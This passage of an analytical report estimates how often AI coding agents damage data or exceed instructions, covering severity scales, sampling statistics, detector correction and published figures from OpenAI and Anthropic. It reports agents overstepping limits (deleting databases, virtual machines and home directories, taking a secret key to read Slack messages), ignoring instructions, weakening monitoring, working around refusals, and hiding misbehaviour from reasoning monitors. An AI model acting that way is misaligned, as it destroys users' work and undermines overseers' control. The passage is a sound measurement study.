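| The backup | Effort/trust cost only | About 0, as no data was lost | Not applicable |

Both scales rate the orders as most severe, but Tang and colleagues' scale ranks the unwanted menu above the false assurance about the backup, while Anthropic's doesn't distinguish between them. Many developers would find the false assurance far more alarming than the menu. Neither scale rates this kind of error well, because a misreport may do no harm by itself and still leave the user exposed to a much larger loss.

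The case of the orders shows a different weakness. The user explicitly asked for the tests, and running them did the damage. A grader who asks whether the user requested the command will leave the case out of any count of unrequested harm, while one who asks whether the user requested the effect will include it. Hazards in the working environment cause this kind of accident, so the count depends heavily on which question the grader asks.

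Neither scale gives much weight to who bears the harm. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes a seven-level scale for agents under attack that does. Level 0 is no harmful effect, and level 1 is an attempt that some control blocked. Levels 2 and 3 are reversible and irreversible actions that affect only the current user. Level 4 is any effect on another party or on shared data. Level 5 is an expansion of privileges, such as giving an outsider standing access to a document, and level 6 is a chain of harmful actions that gets worse with each step. On this scale, an unwanted calendar invitation to a stranger (level 4) ranks above the permanent loss of the user's only copy of a manuscript (level 3). That ordering makes sense for a security team worried about leaks, but an insurer who pays for lost work might well prefer the reverse.

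All three scales are ordinal, meaning their levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. A 10 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 5, so an average severity score has no clear meaning. Publishing the rate of errors at or above each severity level is safer, because one company-wide disaster then stays visible among a thousand overwritten scratch files.

### The flagged-session comparison

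Anthropic applied its two scales to real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had opted in to data use, and Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged all of them for review. A model graded each session. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested, and the company presents this as evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

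Both percentages have flagged sessions as their denominator. The rate across all sessions is:

rate = (flagged sessions ÷ all sessions) × (share of flagged sessions with harm) + rate of harm in sessions that the pipeline did not flag

Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates. Suppose that the pipeline flagged 1 in every 1,000 manually approved sessions and 3 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions. The order then reverses:

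| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sessions with unrequested harm at level 7+ (reported) | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Flagged sessions per 1,000 (invented) | 1 | 3 |
| Harmful sessions found per 100,000 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

If the pipeline flagged both kinds of session equally often, auto mode would be ahead by the full 6.3 to 2.4. The two modes would be equal if it flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That is possible, since auto mode lets agents work longer without interruption, and a longer session has more actions that could trigger a flag. But the pipeline could also have flagged manual sessions more often, in which case auto mode's advantage would be larger than it looks.

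The comparison also depends on the exposure unit. If auto mode sessions averaged 120 actions and manual ones 40, the rates in the last row would become 0.6 and 1.6 per million actions, and auto mode would again have the lower rate. Correcting for missed cases could have the same effect. If the pipeline had caught 90% of harmful auto mode sessions but only half of the harmful manual ones, the true rates would be 8.0 and 12.6 per 100,000 sessions. These numbers are invented, but the published comparison is compatible with all of them.

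The two groups of users probably differed as well. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so its users had chosen it, perhaps because they were more experienced or had long jobs to run. The 6.3% may also include actions that users approved at a prompt without having asked for them, so it is not a measure of unauthorised actions.

The experiment with paid testers is better evidence for Anthropic's decision. The automatic check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%. This result doesn't depend on flagging, because all 1,053 testers saw a dangerous command. But they were working in a test environment and may have been less careful than they would be with their own data, and the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent proposes a dangerous command in ordinary use. To turn the flagged-session comparison into base rates, Anthropic would have to publish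 the flagging rate for each mode and grade a random sample of the sessions its pipeline did not flag.

### Actual or potential harm

Tang and colleagues grade errors by the harm that occurred, and there is a good case for this. Losses can be checked, and they are what users and insurers care about. Grading potential harm invites speculation, because almost any command could be catastrophic in some imaginable setting.

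But actual harm depends partly on luck. The colleague in the earlier example could lose a minute or a day to the deleted branch, depending on which computer she was using, which the agent could not have known. The same agent would look less dangerous if its customers kept good backups than if they didn't. The grade also changes with time. Crane's loss at PocketOS was hard to reverse on the Saturday he spent rebuilding bookings, but Railway later recovered everything. Serious losses are also rare, so counting only those leaves little to learn from.

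Grading potential harm avoids some of these problems if graders consider only the facts at the moment of the action: which systems the agent could reach, whether a backup existed, and who else relied on the data. Running a delete command on a scratch copy would then get a low grade, and running it on the only copy would get a high one, whatever happened next. Graders could also grade blocked attempts as if nothing had stopped them. Owiredu-Ashley instead puts every blocked attempt at level 1, which is reasonable for judging a defence but hides how dangerous the agent would be without one.

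It is probably best to record both potential harm and actual loss, without mixing them in one rate. Potential harm should determine the severity grade, since it reflects the agent's behaviour better. The data's owner can enter the actual loss in a separate field after a few weeks. In the invented example, the false report about the backup would be a near miss with high potential harm and no actual loss.

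### Who should grade the errors?

The person who suffered the loss knows best what the data were worth, but may not be the user and may not know what the agent did. If an agent quietly posts customer records to a public page, the developer loses nothing and the customers don't know it happened.

Outside experts can read the trace, but they don't always agree on severity. The two researchers who labelled 100 breakdowns for Tang and colleagues gave the same severity in 71% of cases. Two AI models agreed at a similar rate, 68%. The disagreements were mainly about whether a breakdown had only wasted effort or had also damaged the system, a distinction that anyone counting consequential errors has to make.

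Models are the only affordable graders for hundreds of thousands of sessions, and they can be very consistent. Owiredu-Ashley had three models from different companies grade 188 sessions from simulated attacks on an office assistant. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, half of the sessions were harmless, and the models read tidy summaries of a small simulated office, which are easier to judge than a real project. All three also scored every escalating chain of harmful actions as a single level 4 action. Models can therefore agree because they share a blind spot, and adding a fourth model might not reveal it.

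A company also has a conflict of interest when its own model grades its own agents, as Claude did in the API study. It would be more credible if a model sorted the sessions using published examples of each severity level, and people outside the company regraded all of the high scores and a random sample of the low ones. Those people would also need to ask the owner of the affected system about anything the traces can't show, starting with whether anyone recovered the data.

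## How many sessions must be examined to measure a rare error?

Reading a trace closely and asking the system's owner what happened takes time, so a company needs to know how many sessions its staff must review to get a meaningful result. For rare errors, the number is large. Several methods can reduce it, but each depends on an assumption that may be false.

### A sample with no errors

Suppose a reviewer reads *n* randomly chosen sessions and finds no consequential errors. The true rate could still be above zero. If every session has the same chance *p* of containing an error, and the sessions are independent of one another, then the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The reviewer can reject any value of *p* so high that a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies

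(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

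To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 sessions, a reviewer needs about 30,000 clean ones. Assuming five minutes per session for illustration, that is 2,500 hours of reading. Even at 90% confidence, the reviewer would need about 23,000 clean sessions, according to the exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004), which works for any confidence level. The paper's example needs only seven patients because it concerns a much more common event, hearing loss that affects up to 31% of people who take a certain cancer drug.

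A small sample with no harmful sessions doesn't rule out a high harm rate. When none of 15 sessions in a replication ended in harm, Wang and colleagues concluded only that the harm rate in the recreated situation was below about 20%. With 30 harmless sessions, their upper limit was about 11%.

The bound also assumes that the reviewer chose *n* in advance. Suppose a product's true error rate is 1 in 10,000, and the team reviews sessions until it has 30,000 clean ones in a row, patching something and resetting the count to zero after each error. Each fresh start has a 5% chance of reaching 30,000, so the team will eventually succeed even if none of the patches lowers the error rate.

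Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a bound on a slightly different quantity, the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure the testers haven't seen before. The bound stays valid however often testers look at it and whenever they stop. They tried it on SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, using an AI judge to find failures and sorting them into 538 categories. The chance of a new kind of failure was about 15% at the start and still not far below 10% after 3,000 simulated draws from the collection. These figures are not rates of consequential errors, because the failures included ordinary ones, but they suggest that a review with a fixed checklist of errors will miss many kinds.

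### A sample with a few errors

If a review finds any errors, the uncertainty of the rate depends mostly on how many it finds. The standard exact interval for a small count contains all the rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. For the invented review that found three errors in 10,000 sessions, the interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 errors per 10,000. A review of that size would find three or more errors only 2.5% of the time at the lower rate, and three or fewer only 2.5% of the time at the higher rate.

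The table shows how the interval narrows if the rate stays at 3 per 10,000 and the review grows.

| Sessions reviewed | Errors found | 95% interval per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 33,000 | 10 | 1.4 to 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 2.0 to 4.3 |
| 333,000 | 100 | 2.4 to 3.6 |

Comparing two products requires even more sessions. If one makes 3 errors per 10,000 sessions and the other makes 1.5, a study would need about 157,000 sessions of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

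AI companies have traffic on this scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They had a candidate model write new replies in real conversations that users had had with an earlier model, counted the misbehaviour to forecast how often it would occur after release, and later compared the forecasts with what happened in real use. Before looking at the results, they set 0.003% as the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, 100,000 conversations without that misbehaviour would give the same upper bound.

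Some of their categories had no cases, and they could not calculate how many times too high or too low a forecast was when the rate was zero, so they replaced each rate with (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1), where K is the number of cases and N the number of conversations. The adjusted rate is useful for comparisons but can mislead a reader who takes it for a safe upper limit. With no errors in 10,000 sessions, it is about 0.5 per 10,000, a sixth of the rule-of-three bound of 3 per 10,000.

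A large sample can't fix every forecast error. The study forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for a way of gaming training rewards, but the rate in real use was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest forecast errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which would remain however many conversations they simulated. Their data also exclude Codex, business accounts and software built on OpenAI's models, so the study doesn't give a rate for coding agents.

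### Sessions from the same project

The rule of three assumes that sessions are independent, but sessions by the same user or in the same project are not, because they share passwords, backups, habits and hazards. In the ROGUE-AI replications, differences between the rebuilt situations explained far more of the variation in harm than differences between models did.

Suppose the 30,000 clean sessions came from 300 projects, with 100 sessions each. If a project's setup entirely determined whether an agent destroyed data, the sessions in a project would be all harmful or all safe. The reviewer would then have only 300 independent observations, and the upper bound would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Real projects fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and a reviewer who doesn't know where should prefer one session from each of 30,000 projects. A vendor with many customers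 can easily collect such a sample, but most employers can't.

If the sample contains errors, the researcher can widen the interval to allow for the grouping. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used a cluster bootstrap for this because many of its comparisons concerned the same paper. It drew whole papers at random with replacement, recalculated the result, and repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the result varied. For agents, the researcher would draw whole projects or users. The method doesn't work for a sample with no errors, because every redrawn sample would also have none and the estimated uncertainty would be zero. In that case, it is safer to apply the rule of three to the number of projects.

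### Correcting the count from an imperfect detector

People can't feasibly read a million tool calls, so companies use detectors, which are rules or models that mark suspected errors. Anthropic published test results for its detector in March 2026. The detector caught 83% of 52 real overeager actions and wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's own employees. The table applies those rates to a million calls, assuming for illustration that 100 of them are real errors.

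| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless calls | 4,000 | 995,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 4,083 | 995,917 | 1,000,000 |

Only 2% of the flagged calls are real errors. A company that reported the flag rate as its error rate would overstate the true rate about fortyfold, even though the detector correctly classifies 99.6% of harmless calls.

There is a standard way to correct for this, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Flags come from real errors that the detector catches and from harmless calls that it wrongly marks:

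flag rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

With the numbers above, this is (0.4083% − 0.4%) ÷ (83% − 0.4%), or about 0.01%, which is the correct rate of 100 errors per million. But a mistake of 0.01 percentage points in the company's false positive rate is enough to make the result meaningless. If the company believes the rate is 0.41%, the estimate is about −21 errors per million, and if it believes the rate is 0.39%, the estimate is about 220 per million.

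Anthropic's test wasn't large enough to give that precision. A false positive rate of 0.4% in 10,000 calls means about 40 false alarms, which gives a 95% interval of 0.29% to 0.54% for the rate. The estimated error rate could therefore be anything from below zero to about 1,400 per million. Measuring the false positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 1.5 million correctly labelled harmless calls. Even then, the estimated error rate would be uncertain by about 120 per million in either direction, which is more than the true rate in this example.

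Recall affects the estimate much less than the false positive rate does. The test contained only 52 real errors, so the detector's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%, but across that range the estimate only falls from about 119 to 91 per million. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which measures the share of Pinterest views that go to rule-breaking content. If 0.1% of views are violations and the false positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the detected violations are false.

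The correction works well for common errors. If 10% of calls were errors, mistaking a false positive rate of 0.4% for 0.41% would change the estimate only from 10% to 9.99%. But it fails when the detector barely separates errors from harmless calls, because the denominator approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the uncertainty can then grow sharply.

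When an estimate is negative, it is better to publish the whole interval, including the uncertainty in both detector rates, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Some analysts replace the negative estimate with zero, as the study of AI reviewers did for values below its false positive rate. That avoids an impossible number, but here it would report 100 real errors per million as zero.

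A detector that flags nothing also gives no information about the true rate if its recall is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the known defect patterns in customer conversations with transaction agents and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. Correcting for recall would still give a rate of zero for that set.

The same work warns against combining rates measured in different units. Anthropic's 0.4% is a rate per call. If false alarms were independent, about 15% of harmless sessions with forty calls would contain at least one, so using 0.4% as the false positive rate for sessions would hugely overestimate the number of harmful sessions. The detector rates must also come from the population the company is measuring. Customers may work differently from Anthropic's employees, and in this example a tiny difference in false alarms matters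 more than all the real errors.

### Stratified review

A company can avoid relying on the false positive rate if people check the flagged calls. In a stratified review, they check the flagged cases heavily, check a random sample of the rest, and weight each result by the number of cases it represents:

errors = errors found among the flagged calls + (errors found in the random sample × unflagged calls ÷ sample size)

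This formula assumes that people check every flagged call. If they check only a random tenth, each error they find in that sample counts as ten.

In the example, reviewers check all 4,083 flagged calls and find the 83 real errors. They also check 20,000 of the 995,917 unflagged calls, so each error in that sample counts as about 50. The unflagged calls contain only 17 errors, and there is about a 71% chance that the sample includes none. If it includes none, the estimate is 83 errors per million calls. By the rule of three, the unflagged calls could contain up to 149 more, for an upper limit of 232. If the reviewers had instead checked 24,083 calls chosen at random from the full million and found two errors, the estimate would also have been 83, but with 95% lower and upper limits of about 15 and 261.

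Stratified review therefore gives a much firmer lower limit but improves the upper limit only slightly, because the upper limit depends on errors the detector missed, which only the random sample can find. The calculation also assumes that reviewers judge every call correctly, which is doubtful given the earlier disagreements between experts.

AI companies' current practice seems to be far from this design. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and staff review about 50 of them. If those 50 were a random sample and none contained an error, then by the rule of three, up to 6% of the flagged transcripts, or 6,000 a week, could still contain one. The sample probably isn't random, because AI agents often review the transcripts first and choose which ones people see. And if people see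 only flagged transcripts, they can't tell how many errors the monitors miss. This process may be a sensible way to find the worst incidents, but it doesn't measure how often errors occur.

Reviewers can also sample suspicious calls more often without dividing them into two groups. Dobi and colleagues give each item a chance of selection that rises with its number of views and with a risk score from a separate model, then weight each result by the inverse of that chance. Across three policy areas, the share of sampled items that were violations was 6 to 11 times as high as when they sampled by views alone. A bad risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When they severely degraded the score in a simulation, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, while the interval widened by 63%.

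Reviewers can rely too heavily on the risk score. In the same simulation, moderate use of the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but very heavy use made it 2.9 times wider than moderate use did. The few violations with low risk scores had very large weights, so the estimate depended on whether the sample happened to include one.

An item with no chance of selection is a more serious problem, since no weight can make up for it. Li and colleagues require every real failure to have some chance of being checked against the true answer, because an AI judge could otherwise keep missing the same kind of failure without the testers knowing. Their best-performing design for saving labels combines the judge's verdicts with random checks. Testers wanted to stop when the chance of a new kind of failure fell below 10%. This took 3,045 sessions on average when people labelled every session, and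 896 human labels but 8,943 sessions with the AI judge. Using the judge therefore makes more sense for a company that already has millions of recorded sessions than for a tester who has to pay to run each one.

### How often agents meet a hazard, and what they do then

Another way to save effort is to measure how often sessions meet a hazard separately from how often the agent then errs. The product of the two, given earlier for a single hazard, can be extended to the whole base rate:

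base rate = (how often sessions meet hazard A × how often the agent errs when it meets A) + (the same for hazard B, and so on) + errors in sessions that meet none of these hazards

Suppose a company wants to know how often its agents wipe live data by running a project's tests. A script checks the settings in 200,000 recorded sessions and finds 100 in which the agent had to test its work and the tests were connected to a live database. Staff read only those 100 traces, rather than all 200,000, and find that the agent ran the tests and destroyed data in 25. The hazard occurs in 1 of every 2,000 sessions, and the agent errs in 25% of those, so the rate is 1.25 per 10,000 sessions. Allowing for chance in both counts, the 95% interval is roughly 0.8 to 1.9 per 10,000.

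Measuring the two rates separately also shows which one has changed. A new model could change how often an agent errs when it meets the hazard, while a host that separates test databases from live ones would make agents meet it less often. A single overall rate would mix the two effects.

If real encounters are too rare, a company could take the second factor from replications such as ROGUE-AI's, but the result would then combine a real-use rate with a replication rate. It could be too high, because real users sometimes step in before the damage is done, or too low, because real sessions are longer and messier than replicated ones. Grouping is also a problem here, since the interval above would be much too narrow if the 100 sessions came from six projects.

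The last term in the formula is the hardest to measure, and it may be the largest. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports how often agents built on 16 models wrote outside the permitted area in benchmark runs. On average, they did so in 24.5% of runs that contained a hazard of that type and in 0.5% of matching runs that didn't. If real sessions had the same rates and 1 in 2,000 contained the hazard, then 10,000 sessions would include about 1.2 errors from sessions with the hazard and about 50 from sessions without it, so a company that counted only errors from the known hazard would miss almost all of them.

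Replications include too few control runs to show how often agents make errors when there is no known hazard. In ROGUE-AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 1 of 549 control sessions, which is consistent with a true rate in those controls anywhere from almost zero to 1%. Finding out whether such errors are as rare as 1 in 10,000 would require checking a random sample of tens of thousands of ordinary sessions.

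## How often do coding agents damage data or exceed their instructions?

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 real coding sessions, roughly enough to measure rare errors. A model read the sessions and counted only the breakdowns that developers complained about, but the results still allow a rough estimate of how often agents do serious damage in real use. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published figures, mostly from simulations and tests.

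### How the study found breakdowns

The sessions come from 1,639 public code repositories. Most are chat histories that developers saved with the SpecStory tool and published on GitHub with their code between September 2024 and April 2026. The other 5,785 come from SWE-chat, whose contributors agreed to share logs of their command-line agents in early 2026. About 12,200 of the sessions took place in a code editor, and most of those with a recorded agent used Cursor. About 8,300 took place on the command line, and four in five of those used Claude Code.

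OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session in full, because an objection in the eighth turn may make sense only given an instruction in the third. It recorded every breakdown, with quotations. To count as a breakdown, an incident had to draw an objection and involve something the developer had asked for or evidently meant.

In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotations supported each record and kept 16,118 of 29,896. Most of the rejected records depended on information missing from the log. For example, a record might claim that the agent never made a change, when the agent could have made it outside the chat text. The rest mainly reflected the model's own standard of good behaviour, with no sign that the developer minded.

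Two experts then read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them genuine. Two annotators rated how completely the model covered 30 sessions, averaging 1.77 out of 2. The study therefore seems to capture most of the breakdowns that developers complained about, with few false positives.

### Broken instructions, overreach and damage

Violations of explicit instructions were the largest category, at 38.33% of the breakdowns. Many were more annoying than dangerous. For example, one agent kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to, and another turned a small database change into a full migration. A few put users' data at risk. In about three-quarters of the violations, the instruction was clear and the log showed no specific reason why the agent ignored it.

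Another 10.20% of breakdowns involved overreach, where the agent did something the developer had not requested and the developer objected. Some agents treated a question as an instruction. When one developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape, the agent changed the shape of the presentation, although the developer wanted every slide in landscape.

Together with the study's totals, these shares imply about 30 constraint violations and 8 cases of overreach per 100 sessions. Most of them probably weren't consequential errors, because the developer could correct them quickly.

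In 90.50% of breakdowns, the developer lost only effort or trust. In 8.44%, or 1,361 episodes, the agent damaged the project or a connected system in a way that was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes, or 0.07%. In the remaining 1%, either the agent did no harm or the log did not show the outcome.

Five of the 11 severe episodes affected external systems and four affected the wider project, such as its version history. One affected the developer's working environment and one the code itself. Most involved an agent crossing an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do. In one, a developer wanted to let customers log in without passwords through Cognito, Amazon's login service. The agent's changes to the Terraform files replaced the existing pool of user accounts and destroyed data. After the developer objected angrily, the agent proposed changes that would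 have deleted the pool again. In other episodes, one agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work.

Damage that is easy to reverse can also be consequential. Tang and colleagues mention an agent that deployed the wrong page to a live site. A developer could probably fix that quickly, but visitors might have seen the page by then.

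### Editors and the command line

The table converts the study's percentages into episodes of damage per 10,000 sessions.

| Damage | Editor | Command line | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage to the project or a connected system | 766 | 521 | 667 |
| Damage outside the code being worked on | 125 | 215 | 161 |
| Damage to external systems | 12 | 41 | 24 |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 4 | 7 | 5 |

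Command-line agents did less damage overall than editor agents, but they damaged external systems more than three times as often per session. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because command-line agents do a wider range of work, including deployment, version control and calls to outside services. The two groups also used different agents on different tasks, and the command-line sessions were longer, so the table doesn't show that the command line itself causes the difference. The last row is based on five editor episodes and six command-line episodes, too few to compare.

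Whether constraint violations were more common on the command line or in editors depends on the measure. In the study, they made up 49.49% of breakdowns on the command line and 32.26% in editors, partly because faulty code accounted for a much larger share of breakdowns in editors. The gap is smaller per 100 sessions, with about 34 violations on the command line and 28 in editors. Per 100 turns, the rate was higher in editors, at about 4.3 compared with 2.5 on the command line.

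Breakdowns per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Constraint violations made up a growing share of them and overreach a shrinking share, but because the overall rate fell, this doesn't show that agents broke instructions more often. The fall may be partly due to the changing mix of sessions, since most of the command-line sessions came late in the period and had fewer breakdowns per turn. The eleven severe episodes are too few to show any trend in serious damage.

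### Five per 10,000 sessions, and how far to trust it

Tang and colleagues do not publish a rate of severe damage per session, but it follows from their totals by simple arithmetic:

11 ÷ 20,574 ≈ 5 per 10,000 sessions

The 95% interval is about 3 to 10 per 10,000. A firm whose developers ran 1,000 sessions a day would see hard-to-reverse damage about every other day if the rate held there. But the interval accounts only for chance variation, and it treats the sessions as independent, although many come from the same projects.

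Mislabelled severity could be a much larger source of error, given the model's 64% agreement with the experts. If 0.1% of the roughly 14,600 breakdowns in the effort-only category had caused hard-to-reverse damage, the count would rise from 11 to 26 and the rate to about 13 per 10,000.

The 64% figure gives almost no information about severe cases, because it comes from a random sample of 100 records that had only about a 7% chance of including any of the 11.

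The researchers also ran the whole process on 500 sessions using a second model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It found 362 breakdowns, and the share that was hard to reverse was "below 2%". That could mean anywhere from zero to seven in 500 sessions, and seven would be 140 per 10,000. The check supports the claim that severe damage is a small part of all breakdowns, but it could not have distinguished a rate of 5 per 10,000 from one ten times as high.

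Researchers could narrow this down by rereading, by hand, all 1,372 episodes of damage and a random sample of the effort-only ones. By the rule of three, they would have to read about 3,000 effort-only episodes without finding severe damage to show that fewer than 0.1% of effort-only episodes involve it.

The estimate could be too high because some of the 11 developers may have recovered their data later, as Crane did at PocketOS. In about 91% of breakdowns, the log does not show whether anybody resolved the problem.

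Other errors make it too low. A developer who discovers a missing file a week later may never mention it to the agent, or may complain in a new session that does not show the cause. Tang and colleagues think their method misses minor bugs more often than it misses violated instructions, because developers tend to fix small bugs without comment. Developers probably complain about serious damage when they notice it, but the study can't include losses that nobody noticed.

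The developers in the study also chose to record and publish their sessions, so they are more likely to be early adopters, and the sample contains little private or internal company work. It isn't obvious whether this raises or lowers the rate. A hobby project may have no live database to destroy, while a company is more likely to have both a live database and backups. Developers may also have held back sessions that embarrassed them.

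Finally, the rate applies to agents with a developer close by. Of the breakdowns with a resolution in the log, 91.49% were resolved only after the developer pushed back, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3%. Tang and colleagues argue that developers currently catch many mistakes before they spread, and that this will become harder as agents do more work in the background. An agent that runs overnight might therefore do serious damage more often than 5 times in 10,000 sessions.

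Together, these problems suggest that 5 per 10,000 is more likely too low than too high, and the evidence doesn't rule out a rate of several per thousand.

A different definition gives a much higher rate on some of the same logs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used specially built judges to search 8,600 transcripts, from SWE-chat and the paper authors' own coding agents, for cases where agents weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. It found severe cases in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions (190 per 10,000), about 35 times the rate of hard-to-reverse damage. The two results are compatible because an agent can weaken a safeguard without causing any immediate loss, and a developer who doesn't notice has no reason to complain.

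### What AI companies report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate from a simulation based on real work. The company had a new model redo the last turn of 54,218 tasks its employees had given Codex, much as Williams and colleagues had done with ChatGPT conversations. Another model simulated the tool responses, so the agent could not damage anything real. An automatic monitor graded each new turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

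GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3, or 6.3 per 10,000 tasks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73, or 13.5 per 10,000. Neither received a flag at level 4.

The figure for Astra is coincidentally close to the estimate of 5 per 10,000 from Tang and colleagues' data. OpenAI counted flags per turn, whether or not any harm would have followed, while the other estimate counts lasting damage per session. If a session had four turns and each were equally risky, Astra's rate would be about 25 flags per 10,000 sessions. The four examples OpenAI published for Astra all concern access and permissions rather than lost data. In one, the user asked the agent to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

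The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either model's rate alone, because both attempted the same tasks. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags.

A more serious concern is that the monitor may have missed a larger share of Astra's errors than of Sol's. It judges a model partly by its written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. This could account for some of the improvement, but the size of the effect is unknown.

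Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had used a similar simulation and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use by its own staff, which is some evidence that the simulation can predict changes between models. In one of the real cases, a user authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of the machines might be lost.

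OpenAI's earlier monitoring of its staff's coding agents found a much lower rate. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months and recorded about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of which came from deliberate tests. That is between 0.1 and 1 alert per 10,000 trajectories, depending on what "tens of millions" means. The simulated rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 13 times higher, but the models, the severity levels and the behaviours the monitor looked for had all changed by then, so the difference doesn't show that agents became more dangerous.

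OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately complained about. This is evidence that the monitor catches errors people notice, but not an estimate of what share of unnoticed errors it catches.

Companies sometimes report how many incidents occurred but not how often the agent was used. In July 2026, developers complained that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, and OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of reports. According to a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, reproduced in Willison (2026), this happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computers without a sandbox to restrict what the program could reach. The model tried to use the variable that stores the home directory's location to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the home directory by mistake.

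OpenAI described such deletions as extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. That may be true across all Codex sessions, but the relevant rate is among sessions with full access and no sandbox. A handful of known deletions would be much more worrying if there were only a small number of those sessions. Settings like this aren't unusual, though. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

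Anthropic's published figures on serious unrequested harm are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. In everyday business use at Gusto, a payroll company and Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one action that Claude Code's automatic check blocked.

That rate counts blocked attempts, and very few of them may be real errors, since false alarms alone could affect about 15% of harmless forty-call sessions, as calculated earlier. But some blocks do prevent real damage. In a session at Anthropic, the check stopped an agent that was trying to end processes across about two thousand groups of programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed colleagues' training jobs. Gusto's engineers could review a random sample of the blocked actions to learn how common such cases are.

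The table lists these rates with the estimate from Tang and colleagues' data. Each row has a different numerator or denominator, so the rates can't be averaged or ranked.

| Source | What counts | Counted per | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Hard-to-reverse damage that the developer objected to | Real session, public logs | About 5 (arithmetic) |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Severe, unpermitted weakening of monitoring or review | Real session, public logs | 190 |
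| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Flag at level 3 or above | Simulated final turn of an internal task | 6.3 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Flag at level 3 or above | Simulated final turn of an internal task | 13.5 |
| IT Brief UK, on OpenAI's monitor | Alert of moderate severity, including deliberate tests | Real internal trajectory | 0.1 to 1 (arithmetic) |

### Why benchmark rates are so much higher

OpenAI has tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several other ways, and the failure rates range from zero to 64%:

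| Situation | How often GPT-5.6 Sol failed |
|---|---|
| The agent has just met a warning or a refusal of access | 64% worked around it |
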